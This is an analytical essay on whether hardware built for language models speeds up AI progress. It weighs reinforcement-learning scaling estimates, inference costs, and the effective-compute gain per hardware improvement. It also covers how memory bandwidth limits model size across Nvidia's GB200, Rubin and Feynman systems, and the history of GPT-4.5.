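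To improve results further, the developer has to raise the performance ceiling. In these experiments, longer outputs, more problems per training step, and a larger model each raised it. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model despite receiving a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Longer outputs and larger models need more hardware, so hardware gains can raise the ceiling indirectly even when more training of the same model no longer helps.

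Low-precision formats account for much of the advertised speed of new accelerators, but they can cause problems in reinforcement learning. One set of accelerators generates attempts while another updates the model, and tiny rounding differences between them can distort training. When the team computed the model's final layer in 32 bits, the performance ceiling of one recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. With their finished recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one. The final layer is a small part of a large model's arithmetic, so computing it in 32 bits should slow training only slightly.

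Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) gives a much-discussed, pessimistic estimate of the gains from reinforcement learning. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, both showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute at inference, but from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI used about 10 times as much reinforcement learning for its next model, o3, as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same result, which fits the pattern.

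Ord then converts this into an equivalent increase in pretraining. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute, which is roughly the increase from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold for the same improvement. By these estimates, four times more inference is equivalent to 2.5 times more pretraining, and four times more reinforcement learning is equivalent to only 1.6 times more.

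Reinforcement learning was nevertheless inexpensive to scale up at first because developers had been doing so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much brings that to only 10%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total training cost 5.5-fold. xAI said in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord expected the other leading developers to reach it soon, with perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before the cheap gains ended.

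Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates rest on very little data, because they come from slopes drawn through a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on their axes. Better algorithms can also steepen the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which were at a much smaller scale than o1, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with added compute as a common older method. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the budget.

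Epoch's objections make the figure of 10,000 too doubtful to rely on. The millionfold figure is weaker still, because one of the studies behind the exchange rate between training and inference was about board games. The broader claim, that reinforcement learning yields less per tenfold increase in compute than pretraining, is better supported because Khatri's curves flatten too. Overall progress has not slowed since Ord wrote, but we can't tell from that how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

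### Longer or cheaper reasoning

Better hardware improves answers most directly by making inference cheaper, because the developer doesn't have to train anything. If tokens cost a quarter as much, a model can reason four times as long for the same price. On the o1 chart, 100 times more inference adds 60 percentage points, so four times more adds about 18 points in the middle of the range. Four times more reinforcement learning adds about 10.

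Much of the gain from early reasoning models came from longer outputs. Ord compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model it was probably based on. At the same output length, reinforcement learning gave a small but noticeable improvement. It also taught the model to make good use of outputs about 30 times longer, which contributed much more. This comparison covers only one pair of models in 2025, so the relative sizes of the two effects may differ in later models. The effects are also hard to separate, because the model could not have used the extra tokens without the training.

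A developer pays for training once, but users pay for longer reasoning with every answer. Ord considers this recurring cost a lasting burden. Epoch AI doubts that it will last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million tokens to reach that score. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

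Better models account for most of that fall. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which explains between a sixth and a quarter of a 5- to 10-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. But chip speed understates what new systems contribute to inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Hardware designed for language models should produce a gap like this one, a factor of nearly 1.8, although improved software probably accounts for part of it.

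A developer can't get the full benefit of cheaper hardware in both training and inference. If hardware becomes four times cheaper, the same training budget buys four times the compute. By the scaling law, that calls for a model about twice as large, which needs about twice as much arithmetic per token. Each token then costs about half as much as before, rather than a quarter, so the same inference budget can cover about twice as many tokens, allowing longer reasoning.

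### More experiments

Most research computing goes into experiments rather than training released models. In one calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put training at a tenth of the total. Better hardware lets researchers test more ideas, and the ideas that work make later training more efficient.

Whitfill and colleagues model both effects on METR's time horizon, its measure of task length. Their estimate of the direct effect comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the developers used much the same methods for every size, so differences in ability come mainly from compute. The time horizon grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.454:

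- 4 times the training compute makes it 4^0.454 = 1.9 times as long.
- 10 times the training compute makes it 10^0.454 = 2.8 times as long.

The estimate of the indirect effect uses a model from the economics of research, in which progress depends on the resources devoted to it and may become harder as the easy ideas run out. If experiments are the only constraint, better hardware raises the time horizon both directly, through training, and indirectly, through better methods. Between 2018 and 2025, the computing power OpenAI used for research and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate. Under this economic model, ten times the hardware would therefore eventually make the time horizon about ten times as long.

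That assumption overstates the effect of hardware, because progress also depends on researchers. In an appendix, the team uses an earlier estimate that gives human labour about two thirds of the weight and experiments one third. With the same staff, ten times the hardware then makes the horizon only about four times as long. If AI systems did most of the research, more hardware would also mean more researchers, and the same formula would make the horizon nearly eight times as long.

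The evidence for the 0.454 exponent is thin. It comes from only two model families, both from before reasoning models became common, and the team tested the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does. A curve with declining returns also fits somewhat better than the line, so more compute may achieve less at the frontier than the exponent implies. METR's measure covers only software tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, questions how useful it is as a measure of capability.

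### How many years of progress is a hardware gain worth?

Effective compute puts hardware and algorithms on one scale by multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate its growth from three factors:

1.5 (more computing per dollar) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11 per year

They round this down to 10. If a tenfold increase in effective compute is one year of progress, a hardware improvement by a factor k is worth log10(k) years. Doubling effective compute is therefore worth 0.3 years, quadrupling it 0.6 years, and increasing it a hundredfold 2 years.

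The factor k must exclude ordinary improvement, because the tenfold growth already includes hardware that gets 1.5 times better every year. Suppose a new rack does four times as much training per dollar as the one sold two years earlier. Ordinary progress would have delivered 1.5² = 2.25 times as much, so the extra factor is 4/2.25 = 1.8. That equals 0.25 years of growth, or about three months. Using the full factor of four would overstate the gain as seven months.

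If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a hardware improvement that multiplies it by k is equivalent to log(k)/log(g) years of that growth. The next table shows the size of this effect.

| Growth of effective compute per year | 2× hardware | 4× hardware | 10× hardware | 100× hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× (spending stops growing) | 0.5 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
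| 10× (Genewein and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 15× (training compute 5×, algorithms 3×) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 30× (training compute 5×, algorithms 6×) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If spending stopped growing, a given hardware gain would be worth more years of progress, but each year would bring less. The threshold for a large gain is 15 ECI points, or one year of progress at today's pace, so comparing a gain with it requires today's growth rate. By the tenfold estimate, hardware designed for language models would have to multiply effective compute by ten, on top of the usual trend, to reach that threshold. A fourfold increase would bring about 9 points.

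Algorithmic progress is the least certain input. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year, and the results of Mertens and colleagues imply about the same rate. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the supposed algorithmic progress may come from better data. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher figure, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so that figure doesn't belong in this calculation.

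Task length provides a rough check on the rule. The table compares estimates based on the work of Whitfill and colleagues with the eightfold yearly increase in task length that 15 ECI points would imply.

| What the extra hardware is used for | 10× hardware multiplies task length by | Years of progress at today's pace | Hardware factor needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 2.8 | 0.5 | About 100 |
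| Training and experiments, same researchers | 4 | 0.7 | About 33 |
| Training and experiments, if only computing limits research | 10 | 1.1 | About 8 |

At the 2019–2025 pace, when the time horizon doubled every seven months, a tenfold increase in training compute was worth nearly 11 months of progress, close to the one year the rule predicts. Progress has since become faster than training compute alone would explain, probably because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The rule may therefore overstate the value of hardware by as much as a factor of two, unless experiments make up the difference. Half a year to a year of progress for each tenfold increase is a more realistic estimate than exactly one year.

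The rule works best for a hardware gain that makes all computing cheaper at once, because in an ordinary year developers also expand reinforcement learning and inference. It fails when a shortage of something other than compute, such as data, limits training. If the data in the earlier example stayed at 30 trillion tokens, the first tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 25%, and the next would cut it by only 15%.

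It also fails when new hardware speeds up only part of the work. Suppose generating attempts takes half the time of a reinforcement learning run, and a specialised chip makes that half four times as fast. The run then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, so it is 1.6 times as fast overall. By the rule, that speed-up is worth at most 0.2 years, and less if reinforcement learning scales as poorly as Ord thinks.

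## Does more linked memory let developers build larger models?

The remaining use for better hardware is to build models too large for today's scale-up systems. Under Nvidia's plans, the memory of such a system would grow about 900-fold between the H100 and Feynman, but this will lead to better models only if memory is what limits model size.

### Why a model can be easier to train than to run

In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the accelerators can process thousands of tokens together. They use the parameters (weights) for all those tokens before reading them from memory again, so the speed of arithmetic limits how fast pretraining runs.

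Generating text is different because each token depends on the ones before it. The accelerators have to read the weights again at every step, and each step gives each user only one more token. One reading can serve many users, but they all have to wait for it to finish. The memory must also hold a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

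If a model is too large for one scale-up system, the developer can divide its layers among several. Each token then passes through the systems in turn, which is called a pipeline. Each additional system makes room for a larger model but increases the time each token takes.

Slow generation also hurts reinforcement learning, because a slow model completes fewer rounds of attempts in the same few months. So a developer could pretrain a very large model but be unable to finish training it properly or run it at a reasonable speed for customers.

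### How large a model can a system serve?

Nesov's *Model size scaling* calculates the limit for each generation of Nvidia hardware. He wants each user to receive up to 80 tokens per second and assumes that the model produces three tokens per pass by guessing ahead. A pass may then take 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

Let t be the time in milliseconds that an accelerator takes to read one full stack of HBM. All stacks are read in parallel, so reading a whole system's memory also takes t. Let N be the number of systems in the pipeline, and suppose that weights fill half the memory and caches fill the other half.

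1. Reading the weights takes t/2 in each system, or N × t/2 for the whole pass.
2. While one group of users is in the first system, other groups are in the others. Each system therefore reads only 1/N of its caches for any one group, which takes t/(2N), or t/2 for the whole pass.
3. The pass takes (N + 1) × t/2 in total. This must be at most 37.5, so N + 1 ≤ 75/t.

For the first Blackwell racks, called GB200, t is 24 milliseconds and 75/t is 3.1, so N is 2. Two racks need 24 milliseconds for the weights and 12 for the caches. Adding a third would raise the total from 36 to 48 milliseconds, which is too slow.

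A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, so a system with M terabytes of memory, half of it used for weights, holds M trillion parameters. A pipeline of N such systems can serve a model with up to about N × M trillion parameters. The table uses unrounded memory figures, and it uses 13 milliseconds for Rubin Ultra, where Nesov gives 12 to 13.

| System | Time to read a stack (ms) | Memory per system (TB) | Systems in the pipeline | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
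|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 20 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server | 30 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack | 24 | 14 | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 36 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack | 13 | 20 | 4 | 83 |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 13 | 110 | 4 | 442 |
| Feynman, eight Kyber racks, first year | 16 | 590 | 3 | 1,700 |
| Feynman, eight Kyber racks, second year | 14 | 740 | 4 | 2,900 |

Memory speed matters more than capacity. A Rubin rack has the same 20 terabytes as a GB300 rack, but it can serve a model four times as large because its memory is nearly three times as fast. The GB300 rack serves a smaller model than its predecessor because its taller memory stacks hold more data but are no faster. This drop occurs only because the calculation assumes that weights and caches fill all the memory. A developer could match the older rack by leaving some of the memory empty.

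The same effect makes the Kyber estimate less sensitive to memory capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) gives Rubin Ultra 1 terabyte per accelerator, or about 147 terabytes per Kyber rack. Nesov assumes shorter memory stacks and gets 110 terabytes. But at the speeds he expects, the taller stacks would take 16 to 18 milliseconds to read, so the pipeline would have three racks instead of four, and the limit would still be about 442 trillion.

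### How large a model does the training compute justify?

In a mixture-of-experts model, sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters. A model with 8 trillion parameters that uses 1 trillion for each token has a sparsity of 8. Pretraining compute depends on the active parameters, so a developer can improve the model by adding inactive ones with little extra compute. The inactive parameters still take up memory, so increasing sparsity this way requires more linked memory.

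A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Nesov estimates from published experiments that a sparsity of 8 gives the same benefit as training a dense model with about three times as much compute, and a sparsity of 30 the same benefit as about six times as much. Sparser models also need more data. He estimates that the best ratio is 40 tokens per active parameter for a dense model, 120 at a sparsity of 8 and 240 at a sparsity of 30.

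His model for 2028, with 2×10^28 FLOP of pretraining and a sparsity of 30, shows how these numbers determine size:

1. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and 240 tokens per active parameter, the compute pays for 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion tokens.
2. Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist to train on, so the developer has 4.5 times too few.
3. He divides this shortfall equally between repeating the data and enlarging the model, a factor of about 2.1 each (the square root of 4.5). The model now has 7.9 trillion active parameters and sees the data 2.1 times.
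4. At a sparsity of 30, it has 240 trillion parameters in total.

The next table compares his estimates with the limits from memory. He assumes a sparsity of 8 until 2027 and 30 afterwards.

| Year of model | Active parameters (trillion) | Total parameters that compute justifies (trillion) | Most that memory allows (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
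| 2025 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 27 |
| 2026 | 1.3 | 10 | 20–27 |
| 2027 | 3.8 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 7.9 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 22 | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 26 | 790 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 48 | 1,400 | 2,900 |

Memory limited model size most in 2024, when developers had enough compute to justify a model more than three times as large as they could serve at the target speed. Blackwell racks removed that limit. In 2027 memory still limits model size slightly, because a model with a sparsity of 30 would need 96 trillion parameters and Rubin racks allow only 83 trillion. From 2028 on, pretraining compute is the only limit.

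The Feynman systems would more than triple a limit that models had not reached, so this part of the calculation counts against the forecast.

### What would the larger models be worth?

Parameter counts overstate the gain. One commenter was amazed that Nesov's models grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028. Higher sparsity accounts for about a fourfold increase, and more active parameters account for a sixfold increase. Nesov replied that pretraining compute grows only 15-fold over those two years and that the change in sparsity adds another factor of two. He guesses that the data shortage reduces the combined gain from 30-fold to about 20-fold.

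The data shortage also makes the models larger. With unlimited data, the 2028 model would have about 110 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion, and the 2031 model would be a quarter of its estimated size. Much of the growth therefore compensates for missing data rather than adding ability. If developers found more data, their best models would be smaller and need less linked memory.

Linked memory contributes only the factor of two, since a developer without it can still train a model with a sparsity of 8. If a tenfold increase in effective compute produces a year of progress, doubling it produces 0.3 years of progress, or between 4 and 5 ECI points, which is less than the 15 points required for a large gain.

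Linked memory would be worth more compared with a world where racks stopped growing altogether. Suppose developers could still serve only 110 trillion parameters in 2031. Even at a sparsity of 8, that year's compute would justify about 450 trillion, so they would have to train models that were nearly dense. The value of sparsity grows roughly with its square root, so the 2031 model would lose a factor of nearly five in effective compute, or about 0.7 years or 10 points. This extreme case assumes that developers would rather give up sparsity than accept slower output, and that sparsity remains as valuable when data is scarce.

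### What if Kyber is late?

Nesov's figure for 2028 assumes that companies will have plenty of Kyber racks by then, but the racks may not start shipping until that year. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* quotes SemiAnalysis' view that Nvidia has no "proven solution" for building larger scale-up systems from Rubin Ultra.

Without Kyber, developers would have to use racks of 72 Rubin Ultra accelerators. Each accelerator has four dies in Nvidia's 2026 roadmap, as Tom's Hardware describes it. Under Nesov's assumptions, such a rack has about 55 terabytes of memory, and a pipeline of four racks can serve a model of up to 220 trillion parameters. If Nvidia has replaced this version with a two-die one, as SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026, the limit is 110 trillion. Both figures are below the 240 trillion that Nesov considers justified,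 so memory would again limit model size in 2028, and Kyber would remove that limit in 2029 or 2030. Part of the gain from linked memory would then move into the forecast period.

The delay would postpone the gain without increasing it. By the same calculation as before, a model with a sparsity of 8 would need about 75 trillion parameters in 2028, which fits even if the accelerators have only two dies. The developer would lose at most the factor of two from higher sparsity, and probably less, because a limit of 110 trillion parameters would still allow a sparsity of about 12.

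Delays to the eight-rack Feynman system would matter for longer. By Nesov's assumptions, a single Feynman rack would have about 74 terabytes, less than a Rubin Ultra Kyber rack. If Nvidia sold only single racks, the limit would stay near 442 trillion, below the 650 trillion he expects compute to justify in 2029 and the 1,400 trillion in 2031. A developer could again reduce sparsity, and at a sparsity of 8 the 2031 model would barely fit.

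Memory speed is another risk. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reports that Nvidia originally specified 4.6 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the Kyber rack. At that speed, reading one rack's 147 terabytes takes 32 milliseconds, and the time allowed is only enough to read one rack. That would limit models to 147 trillion parameters, a third of Nesov's estimate. The specification is probably out of date, because it implies about 2 terabytes per second for each memory stack, less than the 2.75 Nesov gives for the ordinary Rubin chips that Nvidia already sells.

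### Why Google could go first

Google's earlier TPUs each had too little memory for their large scale-up systems to be very useful for giant models. The later Ironwood TPU has more memory, and companies were installing gigawatts of Ironwood systems in 2026, some of them for Anthropic. Nesov expected these systems to serve models of about 30 trillion parameters to large numbers of users by late 2026 or early 2027.

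He doubts they could go much further. He suggests that the practical limit may be well below 100 trillion, because data for a distant TPU must pass through others. Kyber avoids this problem by using switches, so it could handle larger models despite having far fewer chips.

Google's lead weakens the case for a jump in capability when Kyber arrives. If very large models were much better, Google and Anthropic could train them first, and the best model would already have most of the benefit. Kyber would then mainly let companies that depend on Nvidia catch up.

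Nesov has changed his view of that lead. In 2025 he expected Nvidia's hardware to serve models of 30 trillion parameters efficiently only in late 2028 or 2029. He now calculates that Rubin racks could serve models of 83 trillion parameters in 2027, mostly because faster memory makes longer pipelines practical.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The speed target matters most. If users accept 40 tokens per second, each pass can take twice as long, and GB200 racks can serve a model with about 70 trillion parameters instead of 27 trillion. If developers require 160 tokens per second, a Kyber rack can serve only 110 trillion parameters, and memory becomes the limit in every year from 2027 to 2031.

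This is the best argument that linked memory will matter after 2029. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens needs 21 minutes at 80 tokens per second, and reinforcement learning repeatedly has to wait for such outputs. Companies may well want much faster generation by then. Nesov's figures also overstate speed, because they leave out network and arithmetic delays. He thinks 60 tokens per second is more realistic for a system designed for 80.

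Number formats matter less. Serving a model in 8 bits instead of 4 halves the limit on model size, but in most years the model that compute justifies still fits. The exception is 2028, when the limit would fall to about 220 trillion parameters, just below the justified 240 trillion.

Pipelines divide a model by layers, but developers can also get around the limit by dividing individual layers among several servers. DeepSeek's engineers did this for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, using servers with eight accelerators each. Each layer has 256 parts called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. The engineers restricted the choice to experts on at most four servers to reduce traffic on the slower network.

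This works, but data has to cross between servers in every layer for every token. The amount of data grows with the number of active parameters, so larger models require more to be sent each time. Nesov therefore treats the memory limit as a point where costs rise sharply. In one of his illustrations, a model twice as large, and so somewhat smarter, costs three times as much to serve. A developer might pay that for a much better model but not for a slightly better one.

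Several commenters think Nesov's models are too large for other reasons. One cites Farseer, a newer scaling law in which the best amount of data per parameter rises with compute, which implies smaller models. Nesov expects the ratio to stay fairly stable, but he admits this is only a prior belief. Another commenter objects that the apparent benefit of ever higher sparsity may be trivial, because with unlimited data a model could become a giant lookup table that needs almost no computing to give an answer. That objection applies more to extreme sparsity than to a sparsity of 30. Nesov agrees that sparsity helps less when data is scarce.

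Cost may be a stronger reason to keep models small. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, demand for inference overwhelmed providers after ChatGPT's release. Training a smaller model on more data than the scaling laws indicated became cheaper overall, because the developer saved money on every answer. Meta, for example, used far more compute for Llama 3 than for Llama 2 but kept the largest initial version at 70 billion parameters.

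Nesov estimates that his 2028 model would cost about 3.3 times as much per token as his 2026 model, because it has six times as many active parameters and Rubin makes arithmetic only 1.8 times cheaper. If the 2026 model is Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens, its successor would cost about $33. Enough customers might pay that for the best model. If not, developers would choose smaller models than memory and training compute allow.

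### How large are the models of 2026?

The leading American companies rarely publish the size of their models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said that Grok 4.20 has 500 billion parameters and that the company was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion. He also estimated that Anthropic's Sonnet models have about 1 trillion and Opus 5 trillion. The Chinese open model GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

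These sizes are all well below the 20 to 27 trillion parameters that Blackwell racks allow, and the largest equals the 10 trillion that Nesov thinks compute justifies in 2026. Musk's larger models are the most informative, since Nesov argues that xAI relies on scale more than its competitors do and would have chosen larger sizes if they had. But a plan to train a model is weaker evidence than a model in use, and Musk can only guess at the size of Anthropic's.

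GPT-6 Astra is another partial check. According to Nvidia, OpenAI trained and served it in Abilene on more than 100,000 Blackwell accelerators. Pretraining on 100,000 of them for three months at 40% utilisation would use about 1.6×10^27 FLOP. By Nesov's method, that much compute would justify a model with about 12 trillion parameters at a sparsity of 8. Two GB200 racks could comfortably serve a model of that size. Neither company has published the size of GPT-6 Astra.

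Outside estimates of model size are too uncertain to settle the question. Nesov puts the early GPT-5 models at 300 to 900 billion parameters, but a commenter who used similar public evidence arrived at about 2 trillion. The memory limit also didn't hold strictly in 2023, when GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters and the calculation allows 1.3 trillion. Long reasoning wasn't yet a concern, so OpenAI could accept slower output. If a model with well over 30 trillion parameters ran on Blackwell racks at normal speed and price, that would show that developers can build much larger models without Kyber.

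## What did earlier hardware changes do for models?

AI hardware was improving long before anyone designed it around language models. Between 2019 and early 2025, the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). About half of this growth came from faster chips and the other half from using more of them.

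### Dividing up past growth

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they began operating. The number of chips per system grew 1.6-fold a year, and so did the speed of each chip. Summit, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 accelerators in 2019. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 newer accelerators. It was more than 50 times as fast as Summit because it had seven times as many chips and each was seven or eight times as fast.

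Training compute has grown faster than the performance of the machines. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year, which leaves a factor of about 2 a year that neither faster chips nor more chips explain. Longer training runs probably account for part of it. Developers can also raise utilisation, give one run a larger share of a system, or train in 8-bit formats. Pilz's figures don't include the gain from 8-bit formats because they measure speed on 16-bit numbers.

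With a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, effective compute has grown like this:

1.6 (faster chips) × 1.6 (more chips) × 2 (longer runs and the rest) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 15 per year

The factors multiply, so each one's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of their product. Faster chips contribute ln(1.6)/ln(15.4), or 17%. The last column of the table splits a year's progress of 15 ECI points in the same proportions.

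| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.6 | 17% | 2.6 |
| More chips | 1.6 | 17% | 2.6 |
| Longer runs and the rest | 2 | 25% | 3.8 |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 40% | 6.0 |

Even the 17% overstates the contribution of better hardware, because the faster chips also cost more. The price of a leading system rose 1.9-fold a year, so speed per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year (2.5/1.9). Epoch AI's figure for chips alone since 2023 is higher, at 1.49-fold. With a fixed budget, better hardware would therefore have contributed 10–15% of the growth, or about 1.5 to 2 ECI points a year. The contribution would have been about the same with a fixed power supply, since speed per watt grew 1.34-fold a year.

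Some of the improvement per chip in the leading systems also came from their owners choosing the best chips available. Across all AI chips, speed on 16-bit numbers rose more slowly, by 1.38-fold a year.

These figures end before the first 72-accelerator racks could affect them. They measure the ordinary rate of improvement, which hardware designed for language models would have to exceed.

### How much algorithmic progress needed scale?

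Algorithms account for the largest share in the table, but some of that share may be due to computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They asked which inventions produced the gain and whether it was the same at every scale.

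They describe a new method's gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C). Most earlier estimates treat f as constant.

One set of experiments replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. The experiments also compared the complete modern recipe with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold because the components' benefits partly overlap.

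Training both kinds of network at several sizes, however, showed that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so those improvements help about equally at any size.

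The other gain that depends on scale came from the Chinchilla scaling law. Earlier advice was to spend most extra compute on larger models, but Chinchilla showed that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small runs, but the difference grows with compute.

The inventions that Gundlach and colleagues considered explain a 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to the compute of 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

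A company that adopted the transformer in 2017 but never bought more computing power would have missed most of this, so some of the 40% in the table should be credited to algorithms and compute together. Better chips account for only a modest part of that shared credit, because most of the growth in compute came from higher spending and longer training runs.

Leading developers already use transformers, so the finding does not imply that future hardware will bring larger gains than transformer scaling laws suggest. The gains would exceed that only if researchers found another method whose advantage grows with scale.

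The 88% is also a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-4 is rumoured to have. No one knows how many developers followed the advice that Chinchilla corrected, either. On the other hand, counting in FLOP leaves out one benefit of matching a model to its hardware. A transformer keeps accelerators much busier than an LSTM does, because it can process a whole text at once while an LSTM has to read it in order.

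### GPT-4.5 and the first reasoning models

Averages over many systems can't show what happened when a particular training system came into use. GPT-4.5 is the best-known disappointment, and *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) gives its history. Glenn Lockwood worked on training clusters at Microsoft while it was supporting a very large training run, and now works at VAST, a data-storage company.

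In May 2024, Microsoft announced a new supercomputer for training GPT-4's successor. OpenAI released the resulting model in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April and shut it down in July. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

Lockwood's conclusion that GPT-4.5 "wasn't very good" is too harsh. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), nearly 9 points above the version of GPT-4o released nine months earlier. When it came out, it was the best model without long reasoning and scored 2 points above the trend for such models.

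GPT-4.5's main problem was that cheaper models soon matched it. An updated DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 137.1 less than a month after GPT-4.5's release. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 in April, the same month OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5. The differences between the three models' scores are much smaller than the uncertainty in those scores.

Reasoning models had already scored higher. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, two months before GPT-4.5 came out. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older system, because that model and GPT-4.5 came out too close together to have been trained on the same supercomputer, Microsoft had mentioned no second giant machine, and OpenAI never described the training as unusually hard. This is plausible, but companies don't announce every machine they use.

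DeepSeek's R1 is firmer evidence that reasoning models needed little new training hardware. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without a new round of pretraining. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, so the new training method added 6.6 points in under a month. According to the table above, faster chips would take about two and a half years to add as much.

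GPT-4.5 still provides some support for building hardware around larger models. Lockwood estimates that one copy of it occupied 15 loosely connected servers, or 120 accelerators. He bases this on its price, which was 15 times that of GPT-4o, and assumes that OpenAI earned the same margin on both models and that GPT-4o fitted on one server of eight H100s. Both assumptions are guesses. If he is right, GPT-4.5 would have fitted in a single rack of the next generation, because 15 such servers hold 9.6 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and the first 72-accelerator rack holds 14 terabytes. The first of those racks reached OpenAI's Texas site in June 2025, when the company had already decided to withdraw GPT-4.5.

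### Were the giant clusters a mistake?

In May 2026, Lockwood argued from this history that the largest training clusters, such as Microsoft's Fairwater and Amazon's Rainier, were designed for a problem that no longer exists. Microsoft bought the Wisconsin site for Fairwater in mid-2023, when GPT-4 had just made scale look like the surest way to a better model. By the time the buildings were ready, researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. He thinks companies finished the clusters mostly because they had already spent so much on them.

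The dates and sizes are public, but Lockwood inferred the motive. He says that his account mixes fact, extrapolation and editorialising, and leaves the reader to tell them apart.

His most direct experience is with the difficulty of training at this scale. A developer who wants the newest accelerators gets the first ones off the production line. The processors, network cards and packaging are new too, so engineers run into errors nobody has seen before and have to watch the run day and night. A model can also go wrong after weeks of apparently stable training, and the developer loses all that work.

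OpenAI seems to have had similar trouble later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that a difficult start with Nvidia's hardware had delayed very large models. Brockman agreed but gave no details.

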